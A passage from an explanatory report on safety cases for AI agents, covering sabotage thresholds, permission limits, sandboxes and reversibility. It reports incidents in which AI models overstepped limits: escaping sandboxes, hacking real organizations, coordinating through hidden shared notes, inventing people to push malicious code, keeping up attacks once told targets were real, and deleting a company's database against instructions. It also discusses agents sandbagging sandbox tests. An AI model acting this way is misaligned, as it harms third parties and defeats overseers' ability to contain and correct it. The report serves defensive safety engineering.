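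It does so through a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a rule that marks some answers as suspect, and then Alice answers the question. She wins if the rule does not mark her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar, equally good answer that the rule does not mark. Alice doesn't know the rule, so favoring one kind of answer is risky, and her best strategy is to spread her choices over all the good answers. If every harmful answer has a similar harmless one of about the same quality, at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless.

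Half is a poor guarantee, and one critic argued that the game could make matters worse, because Bob could choose a rule that marks harmless answers as suspect and so push an otherwise well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. The reply was that harmful answers are rarer and harder to combine with good work, so an Alice who spread her choices widely would mostly give harmless answers. Even the more modest goal of stopping Alice's bad answers from consistently serving the same hidden aim would be useful, because five of them would then be much less likely to add up to a successful sabotage. The proposal leaves open whether the game would work for models with limited computing power.

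### Estimating the threshold

The first subclaim, that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, is hard to support because a list of known attacks can't establish a minimum. Suppose a team of experts finds three ways to sabotage a paper, which take 12, nine and seven bad actions. This shows that Z is at most seven, but the safety case needs a lower bound, and an attack the team hasn't found might take only two. A long search that finds nothing shorter gives some reassurance, but how much depends on whether the searchers are as inventive as the agent.

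A developer can get firmer support by designing the research so that sabotage requires several steps. Suppose the developer accepts a result only if at least three of five experiments agree. A saboteur would then have to corrupt three experiments, which should take at least three bad actions. This fails if the experiments share anything important. If all five calculate their scores with the same code, one bug could corrupt every result, and Z would be 1.

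The deployment's design affects Z for accidents too. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building software and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, so one action was enough to cause a serious loss. The agent still passed its test. In the offline data center, the same action could destroy at most 12 hours of work, because nothing there outlasts the run.

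The threshold also depends on what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues leave as an open question. An agent might write a 300-line program with five flaws. If the developer counts the program as one action but the experts count each flaw as one, the agent could reach a threshold of five with one bad action.

Even a good estimate of Z may become outdated, because online training can make the agent more capable, which could lower Z. Buhl and colleagues offer no specific remedy. The developer could repeat its threat modeling whenever the model improves noticeably, but it may retrain the model within a single run, and experts cannot redo their analysis each time.

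The final checks may also raise Z less than expected, because repeated debates can miss the same flaws. Suppose each debate about a paper misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If the misses are independent, five debates will all miss it only once in 100,000 times. If the misses come from a blind spot in the judge, all five debates may miss it together, and the figure stays at one in ten. A shared blind spot is a real possibility because the debaters, the checker and the agent are all versions of the same model. Bowkis and colleagues also note that training agents to win approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Repeating the same review will do little to catch those mistakes.

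The error rate is too high to protect against a catastrophe if the experts have overlooked a single action that is enough to cause one. If errors are independent, 63% of runs contain at least one bad action. Clustering would put the same errors in fewer runs, but the figure would still be about 45% with the clustering found in programming. Even the strictest reading of the error rate would not help, because it allows one bad action in every run.

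A small doubt about Z can therefore affect the result more than the rest of the calculation does. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that sabotage takes five bad actions, but thinks there is a 5% chance that one would be enough. If errors are independent, this doubt raises the chance that a given run contains enough bad actions from 0.4% to 3.5%, and the one-action case accounts for nine-tenths of the 3.5%. Improving the estimate of the error rate would barely help. The developer would do better to look for single actions that could cause the whole loss and remove the agent's ability to take them.

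The three threats may have different thresholds, and the lowest one limits the strength of the whole safety case. Sabotaging a paper might take many steps, but one malicious file could be enough if someone opened it on a connected computer. Buhl and colleagues do not estimate Z for malicious code or for escape.

If one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe (Z = 1), the deployment is high-stakes and online training no longer helps. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose several actions and using debate to evaluate them before it takes one. They expect this to reduce the losses but not to make key claim 4 fully hold. The alternative is for the agent to have a much lower error rate. To keep the chance of a bad action below one in 1,000 per run, it could make no more than about one error in a million actions. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million actions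 without a bad one, or four years of runs at two a day.

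## Permission limits and sandboxes

A developer can remove an agent's ability to take a damaging action instead of trying to make the action rare. If an agent has no way to delete a database, its errors can't delete it, however frequent or clustered they are. In terms of the formal definition, limiting access can lower the damage bound, ρ, for all of the agent's actions at once.

To use permission limits and sandboxes in a safety case, the developer lists every channel through which the agent's actions can affect the outside world. The developer then removes the channels the task doesn't require, narrows the rest, and argues that nothing the agent can still do would cause great harm.

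It is hard to list every channel through which an agent could cause harm. Buhl and colleagues could reduce the threats from their offline research agent to three because only its finished work left the data center. An office agent may have dozens of channels, including emails, payments, shared folders and other agents that read its output. Some companies don't know which agents they have. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems, although a security firm commissioned it.

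### Least privilege, credentials and allow-lists

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. It is the first technical control in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA for organizations that train or test highly capable agents.

Much of an agent's access comes from its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. An agent that uses an employee's login can do whatever that employee can. A narrowly scoped credential permits only one kind of request, such as reading a single table of a database, and ideally expires when the job ends so that another agent that finds it later can't use it. The developer can also keep the credential from the agent by having a separate program attach it to approved requests.

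An allow-list names what the agent may use or contact, and software refuses everything else. A block-list names only what the agent may not use, so it protects only against dangers that someone foresaw. TechInformed reports that in May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries advised companies that adopt agents to use allow-lists of approved tools and trusted sources for third-party software.

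Network isolation, usually the most important part of a sandbox, cuts an agent off from all other computers, or all but a few. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of tools from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the sandbox runs the commands that a model issues, such as code it has written. The model usually runs elsewhere, so even a tightly sealed sandbox needs one open connection to carry commands in and results out.

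A reset, like the one in the offline data center, replaces the agent's environment after each run. It can't recall emails the agent sent or delete files the agent saved outside that environment.

### One agent's permission list

Suppose a furniture maker wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The quickest way to set it up would be to give it an accountant's login, which can read every mailbox, change any record and pay anyone. Applying least privilege might leave five permissions:

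| Permission | Limit | Worst result of one bad action by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | The invoices mailbox | None, unless the agent passes the contents on |
| Read records | Purchase orders, deliveries and agreed prices | None, unless the agent passes the contents on |
| Edit supplier records | Contact details and bank account numbers | A wrong number that delays a payment |
| Pay invoices | Up to $2,000 each, to suppliers on file | A wrong payment of $2,000 |
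| Send email | Suppliers on file | A confusing or rude message |

No single entry would worry the company much, but some are dangerous together. The agent may pay only suppliers on file, but it can also edit the file. By changing an account number and paying an invoice, it could send the company's money to any bank account. At 300 payments a day, it could send out $600,000 before the next morning.

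The agent could do this without a harmful aim, for example if it believed a forged letter saying that a supplier had changed banks. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so they would not apply it here, but the company would still lose the money. The remedy is to let only employees change account numbers. More generally, an agent should not be able to edit a list that limits what it can do.

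An agent that can both read agreed prices and email suppliers could tell one supplier what its competitors charge, although each permission is also harmless on its own. The company could prevent this by having software fill in standard messages using only the recipient's own records, so the agent only chooses which message to send. A supplier with an unusual question would then have to wait for a person to answer.

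Five permissions form 10 pairs and 10 groups of three. Twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for most reviewers to examine one by one. It is easier to start with the harms, such as money or confidential data leaving the company, and ask which permissions together would make each harm possible.

Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent can read contracts and another can email anyone, the two can leak a contract as long as they can exchange messages. To prevent unauthorized coordination, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting communication between agents to the intended channels.

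### Limits that software enforces and instructions to the model

The furniture maker could leave the agent's permissions alone and tell it never to change a bank account number. This is easy and might work almost every time, but an instruction can only make bad actions rarer, not limit the damage each one can do.

AISI tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment as approval. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed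 signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test.

However, software can't enforce everything the developer wants. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that permission to use a tool does not authorize every use of it. A research agent may be allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact its maintainers. The furniture maker's software can check a payment's amount and recipient, but it can't tell whether the chairs arrived with broken legs. The agent has to judge that, and a safety case should assume that it will sometimes be wrong.

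### Three premises behind a sandbox

A developer who relies on a sandbox to keep stakes low needs three premises:

1. The barrier is really in place.
2. The barrier holds against this model.
3. Whatever the barrier deliberately lets through is harmless.

All three premises have to be true. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each reported incidents in which one of these premises had failed. The organizations had been testing how well AI models could hack into computer systems.

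### Anthropic: the barrier was missing

Anthropic gave its Claude models simulated networks built by the company Irregular and asked them to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic believed the networks had no internet connection and told the models so. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the networks were connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of 141,006 reviewed runs, a model had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in all. Four of the runs hit the same company, where the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. By publication, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

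The evidence for the barrier was two companies' beliefs about each other's work. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would probably have shown within seconds that they were wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

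Anthropic also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the stated fact is false, the model has no instruction to follow.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar intrusion from a test it had run with Irregular, and that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue. Two developers with separate safety procedures had relied on the same mistaken assumption. A developer that uses someone else's sandbox needs evidence about that sandbox, however good its own practices are.

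Anthropic's first list of affected runs was incomplete. On September 9, the company reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

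In its September analysis, Anthropic also partly withdrew its original explanation. In July, it had said that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the targets were real, its model Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had stopped on its own during the original incident continued in most of the replays.

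A well-trained model may notice that a barrier is missing and behave as if it were there. A safety argument can count this behavior when estimating the model's error rate, but can't treat it as a substitute for the barrier.

### OpenAI: the barrier did not hold

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had left a sandbox and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking problems, and were looking for the answers to it. The sandbox had no direct internet access, and its one permitted connection was to an internal service from which the models could install software.

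Unlike Anthropic's, this barrier existed, and OpenAI had tested it. The false assumption was that the installation service was secure. The models found previously unknown flaws in it.

The agents caused damage well beyond the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

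The barriers between agents also failed. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone, but they used the installation service to leave each other notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research covering the week of July 7 to 13. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the shared notes that week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

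Calculations that treat runs as separate are unreliable if the runs share notes. If 1,200 of the 1,000-action runs in the earlier sabotage example could build on each other's work, they would amount to one run with about 1,200 bad actions, and sabotage takes only five. A developer who calculated the risk separately for each sandbox would miss almost all of it.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes. When the service broke down in early July, the people who responded did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They removed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes. By July 8, when the rebuild was complete according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had found another way to the internet and started new notes.

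Fixing a known flaw restores the barrier only if the model can't find another. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They also want operators to confirm that allow-lists, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

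It is hard to show that a barrier will hold against a particular model, because the result of a sandbox test depends partly on the attacker's ability. Last year's model failing to get out is weak evidence that this year's will fail too. Anthropic recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before any evaluation begins, under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. This at least tests the barrier against the model it has to contain. The result could still mislead if the model tries less hard in this test than it does later, and a model with hidden aims would have a reason to hold back.

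OpenAI is also reducing its reliance on any single barrier by building its networks so that breaking into one workload or service does not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. The safety case can then hold despite one unknown flaw, but perhaps not if the same model can find two.

### AISI: the open channel was not harmless

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

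In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that several cases had come close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance.

The sandbox itself worked, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI had wrongly assumed that agents would use the internet only for the purpose it had in mind. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

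A reset would not have contained all of this, because some of the agents' work was outside the sandbox. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found these messages and used what the first agent had left.

AISI could have installed the necessary tools in advance or allowed access to only a few websites. Even a short allow-list can be risky, because many sites that supply software also accept contributions from the public. The developer has to check what an agent could send to each permitted site as well as what it could download. In the OpenAI incident too, a connection meant for receiving software became a way to send messages.

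Later experiments suggest that better information would not have stopped Mythos 5. AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the exercise, but it did not attack less often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

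The same open channel could therefore be far more dangerous with one model than with another. If a developer responded by choosing the better-behaved model, the deployment's safety would depend on that model's error rate. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October 1, it had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

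### How far the incidents apply to ordinary use

These conditions were unusual because the testers had told the models to hack and all three organizations had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three intrusions it reported in July. OpenAI built a new test after its incident and found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

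Many of the tasks were also close to impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their shared notes were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a setup mistake made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. Other AISI agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

The rates are therefore weak evidence about everyday agents. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but BTW Media notes that the runs differed in model, date and configuration, so the total reflects the scope of a review, not a failure rate. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, comes from versions of models that the public can't use.

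The false premises, however, were claims about the deployment. An environment with an open internet connection is not isolated, whatever the model inside it is doing. OpenAI also found unintended internet access in training runs from May onwards, so the weakness was not limited to hacking tests. When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

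Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time if the agent behaves well. Suppose the furniture maker's bank never activated the $2,000 limit. The company's only protection would then be the agent's low error rate, but the agent might pay thousands of invoices correctly, and each month without an accident would seem to confirm that the deployment was low-stakes. The company would find the fault on the first day if it tried to pay one dollar more than the limit to an account it owns.

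Tighter limits have drawbacks that developers won't always accept. AISI wanted internet access because an exercise without it would have measured less of what the models could do. OpenAI's stricter controls slowed its research. The furniture maker can't isolate its agent completely, because the agent's job is to pay people. Even with every limit working, the agent could send $2,000 to the wrong supplier, and the cost of that mistake depends on whether the company can get the money back.

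## Reversible and irreversible actions

An agent's permissions limit what it can damage, and the damage is shorter-lived if someone can undo the agent's actions. If an action can be reversed completely, the only losses are the harm it does in the meantime and the effort of reversing it.

Suppose the furniture maker has a second agent that sets prices in its online shop. The agent lists a $400 table at $40, and customers buy three an hour. Correcting the price takes seconds, but the company loses $1,080 an hour until someone does. If an employee notices after an hour, the mistake costs about $1,000. If it happens on a Friday evening and nobody checks the price for 60 hours, it costs about $65,000.

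The damage bound, ρ, is small for this mistake because the aligned model that is assumed to take over would correct the price at its next step. The wrong price therefore counts as a loss of only a few dollars, as does each later decision that leaves it wrong. These losses add up to $65,000 across everything the agent did that weekend. A developer can truthfully report a tiny ρ for a mistake like this, but ρ is of little use without the number of decisions that pass before a correction.

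### Three requirements for undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring exactly what was there before an agent acted:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state.
2. The operator can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The furniture maker can restore the price of the table, because the shop's software keeps old prices and any manager can re-enter them. It can't undo the orders customers have already placed at $40. A $2,000 payment to the wrong supplier also fails the second requirement. Even with a perfect record of the payment, the company can't recover the money itself, because only the supplier or a bank can send it back.

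When an action fails one of these requirements, the company may still be able to compensate for it. Compensation produces a different state that the people affected will accept, rather than restoring the earlier one. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but the company may have paid a card fee and the customer remembers the mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes on this basis. The examples below are for the furniture maker:

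| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a delivery | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | Booking a van that the company can cancel for $30 | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
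| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing an employee's access to the accounts | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Sending the customer list to a competitor | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action with several effects belongs in the class of its worst effect, and an action that the software doesn't recognize goes into R4. An operator can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

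The classes do not measure severity, and they assume the tool works as intended. A safety case would therefore need separate arguments about how much harm occurs before recovery and what happens when a tool malfunctions.

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Most (62%) only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (21.5% of all the tools) are in R4 and only 31 are in R1.

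This looks much worse than the 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic judged irreversible in its sample, but the two figures use different definitions and count different things. Agents may have many irreversible tools and seldom use them. The share of calls is more informative for estimating how much harm an agent usually does, but the damage bound depends on what the agent could do, so a tool matters even if the agent has never used it.

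The classifications are uncertain. AI systems helped to draft them, and the only reviewer, Sufi, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi's ratings matched the original class for 75 of 148 tools, were higher (less reversible) for 67, and were lower for six. The disagreement was sharpest for R1. The sample included all 31 tools that the original list had put in that class, but Sufi put only two tools there. Some of the differences came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A developer who claims that an action is exactly restorable should expect a skeptical reader to dispute those assumptions.

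The experiments also showed that undoing an agent's action can remove a colleague's later work, a problem the three requirements don't cover. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the experimenters undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. This restored the copy perfectly but erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. In Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, a command meant to remove the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

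Two safer ways to undo an edit are to restore the file only if nobody has changed it since, and to merge the versions. Merging removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they had worked on different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, neither method undid the agent's edit, and a person would have had to resolve the conflict. Undoing a mistake therefore gets harder the longer people keep working on top of it, even if the mistake itself does no harm.

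Waghmare and Sufi applied such a scheme to recorded runs by one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see how often it would interrupt an agent. In 1,209 harmless runs, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about once in every five actions. A simpler rule that requires approval before any change would have required it 1,895 times, so the detailed classes did not reduce interruptions. In runs under attack, the software covered all 29 harmful actions that they could trace, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but the whole advantage came from treating web pages as places where an agent might leak data.

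Nobody was asked for approval in these runs, so the runs can't show whether people would have made good decisions or prevented any harm. The recovery experiments used small, invented files and databases. These experiments are good evidence that particular undo methods can fail, but not of how often undoing works in practice.

### Looking for a way back before acting

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar classification, but to let users change their minds while an agent is working. It classifies actions as idempotent (here meaning that they change nothing), reversible, compensable or irreversible. Its main result is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning can avoid the work of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that a smarter agent can avoid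 some mistakes, but the operator has to change the tools to make mistakes easier to correct, for example by adding a way to cancel or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. The schemes also treat creating and deleting differently. For Zhai and colleagues, creating a file is reversible because deleting it is an exact inverse. But an exact inverse is only guaranteed to work if nothing else has happened since. Waghmare and Sufi created a database table, let someone else add a row, and then deleted the table. The database looked just as it had before the agent acted, but the new row was gone.

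Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. This is a poor measure for a safety case because an agent with 99 harmless tools and one that deletes the company's database has a ratio of 99%.

Scoring a plan by its weakest step avoids this problem. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with software that looks for a sequence of undo steps before it lets an agent act. People list in advance which actions reverse or compensate for which others, and how reliably. If undoing a plan takes three steps with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the plan scores 0. The software blocks anything that scores below 0.8.

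Kang and colleagues tested the software on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six models. Agents completed their tasks better with it in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the gains came mainly from weaker models in the airline tests. The strongest model's average score in the shop fell from 0.38 to 0.17, so the protection can make agents much worse at their tasks. Task scores do not measure how much harm the software prevented. Kang and colleagues also describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, because nothing in the test carried it out.

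*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that pairs actions with ways to undo them, logs what the agent does, and works backwards through the log if the job fails. The order matters because, if an agent created a supplier's record and then paid the supplier, the payment has to be dealt with before the record is deleted.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working memory and its environment to an earlier point, while keeping information about what went wrong. Restoring only the memory can be dangerous. For example, an agent that has forgotten paying an invoice may pay it again, because restoring its memory does not reverse the first payment. Waghmare and Sufi cite a tool that guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects.

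*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier state and requires it to give a reason. This can prevent a lot of wasted work, because agents often detect that they are stuck. But an agent that wrongly judges that it is doing well has no reason to request a rollback, and one with a harmful aim would avoid it. A safety case should therefore count only rollbacks that people or independent software can start.

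There is little evidence on how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other information between tasks. Only 27 included any mechanism for rolling back decisions that this information had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The survey was not exhaustive, but it deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real. For now, a developer who wants a recovery rate for a safety case will have to measure one by practicing recovery on its own systems.

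### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software meant for testing. He wrote that it ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

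The deletion took one request and nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted them too. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

PocketOS believed that the agent's credential could only manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's Railway account. The agent wrongly assumed that its request would affect only the test environment. PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing enforced the instruction.

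The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

PocketOS very probably got its data back, though accounts differ. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway, the company's supplier, had recovered the data. Railway confirmed this, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the past few months' data, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*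 reported a partial backup with significant gaps, but both repeat the situation in Crane's original post, which he wrote before the recovery.

The restored data came from a second set of backups that Railway keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. Once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, the restoration took 30 minutes. Until then, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS had to act as if the loss were permanent.

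The deletion was in class R3 because a full copy existed, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help. The same deletion would have been easier to reverse if a person had made it through Railway's website, where customers had 48 hours to cancel. Requests sent by software, including the agent's, took effect immediately. A developer who classifies an action therefore has to check every route by which the agent could take it.

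PocketOS had a catastrophe threshold of one for the loss of its database. The agent did several questionable things beforehand, but a single request caused the loss, and no number of correct actions before or afterwards would have prevented it. Experts can find such requests in advance by working out the worst that a single request could do with each credential an agent might find, including those meant for other jobs.

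PocketOS's ordinary backups did not raise this threshold, because one request removed access to both the data and the backups. The second set helped because the agent's credential did not give access to it. A backup belongs in a safety case only if the agent has no way to delete, overwrite or hide it. Access matters as much as location, so even a copy on another continent gives no protection if the agent has the password. A copy on a disk that nobody can rewrite could be safe in the same building.

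Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume or its backups, however the deletion is requested. The company says in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a support forum thread, that it is also separating backups from volumes.

These changes protect against another deletion like the one at PocketOS, but not against every loss of data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the same kind of rescue after accidentally deleting tables from inside a database. The customer had read that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. The answer was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not reverse a command inside a volume that still existed. The customer was trying to rebuild the data from a copy of the remaining files. "We have backups" is therefore too vague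 a claim for a safety case. The developer should list the damaging actions the agent could take and show by testing that the backup reverses each of them.

### Emails, secrets, packages, drafts and models

Whether the harm from a sent email can be repaired depends mostly on what the email said. If an agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction an hour later will usually repair the damage. If it sends one supplier another supplier's contract, a correction only draws attention to the contract. An operator can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that they are easy to cancel before any outsider receives them. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the messages before they leave.

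The harm from a leaked secret also depends on whether the company can cancel the secret. If an agent publishes a password, the company can cancel it and issue a new one, which limits future harm but does not undo anything an intruder did in the meantime. The company has no such remedy if the agent publishes a patient's medical history. A company can therefore reduce the damage from leaks by giving agents only secrets that it can cancel, and by practicing the cancellation.

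A published software package can spread beyond its publisher's control. For example, 15 real systems installed a harmful package from Anthropic's tests. Withdrawing a package stops new installations, but the publisher has no authority to remove existing copies from other people's computers and may not know who has them. Copies keep accumulating until the package is withdrawn, so a publication that is compensable after a minute can be irreversible after a day.

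Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone closes a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopens it. Text typed into a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If the web page saved a copy after every change, the plain text came back in all three. An agent that tidies up browser tabs could therefore destroy an afternoon's writing on one website and do no damage on another, using the same command. An operator can't tell from a tool's name or description whether an action is reversible, and has to test it where the agent will work.

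The effects of training a model on bad data are hard to reverse fully. If the developer kept a copy of the model from before the training, it can restore that copy exactly, but it loses everything useful the model learned afterwards. The developer also has to know when the bad data arrived, or it may restore a copy that has already trained on it. Restoring an earlier copy does not undo the effects of answers the model has already given, which is a particular problem if people have relied on its research or other models have trained on its output.

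Online training has the same limit, since it makes an agent less likely to repeat a mistake but doesn't undo it. The argument for low stakes therefore also needs either a way to reverse what the agent has already done or a reason to think the company can tolerate the damage.

### Noticing in time

Many actions are reversible only for a while. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume. Suppose a company's agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The company can cancel the deletion until 6 p.m. on Sunday, but if nobody works at weekends and the loss sets off no alarm, the staff will find out at 8 a.m. on Monday, 14 hours after the deletion became permanent.

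Under the formal definition, deleting the volume on Friday causes very little loss, because an aligned model would cancel the deletion at once. If the agent can still cancel it, almost all of the loss comes from its last decision before 6 p.m. on Sunday, when it does something else instead. The damage bound has to cover that decision too, so it is as large as if the deletion had been permanent from the start.

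Reversibility can therefore greatly reduce the average cost of a mistake without reducing the damage bound. Suppose cancelling the deletion in time costs $200 and missing the deadline costs $500,000. If the staff miss one deadline in 100, the average cost of a deletion falls to about $5,200, but the worst case is still $500,000. If a company could not survive losing $500,000, the deployment is low-stakes only if the company can show that someone will always act before the deadline, or that the agent will make so few deletions that the staff are very unlikely to miss a deadline.

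Obvious mistakes are the easiest to reverse. PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because its software stopped working. If the agent had instead changed the return dates of a few bookings, the rental firms might have blamed their own staff for weeks. If a company keeps each nightly backup for 30 days and discovers a corrupted record 40 days after the error occurred, every backup it still has contains the error. Ding and colleagues warn of a similar danger in agents that remember earlier work, because false information planted in an agent's memory can go unused until long after that session. Restoring last week's memory would then restore the false information too.

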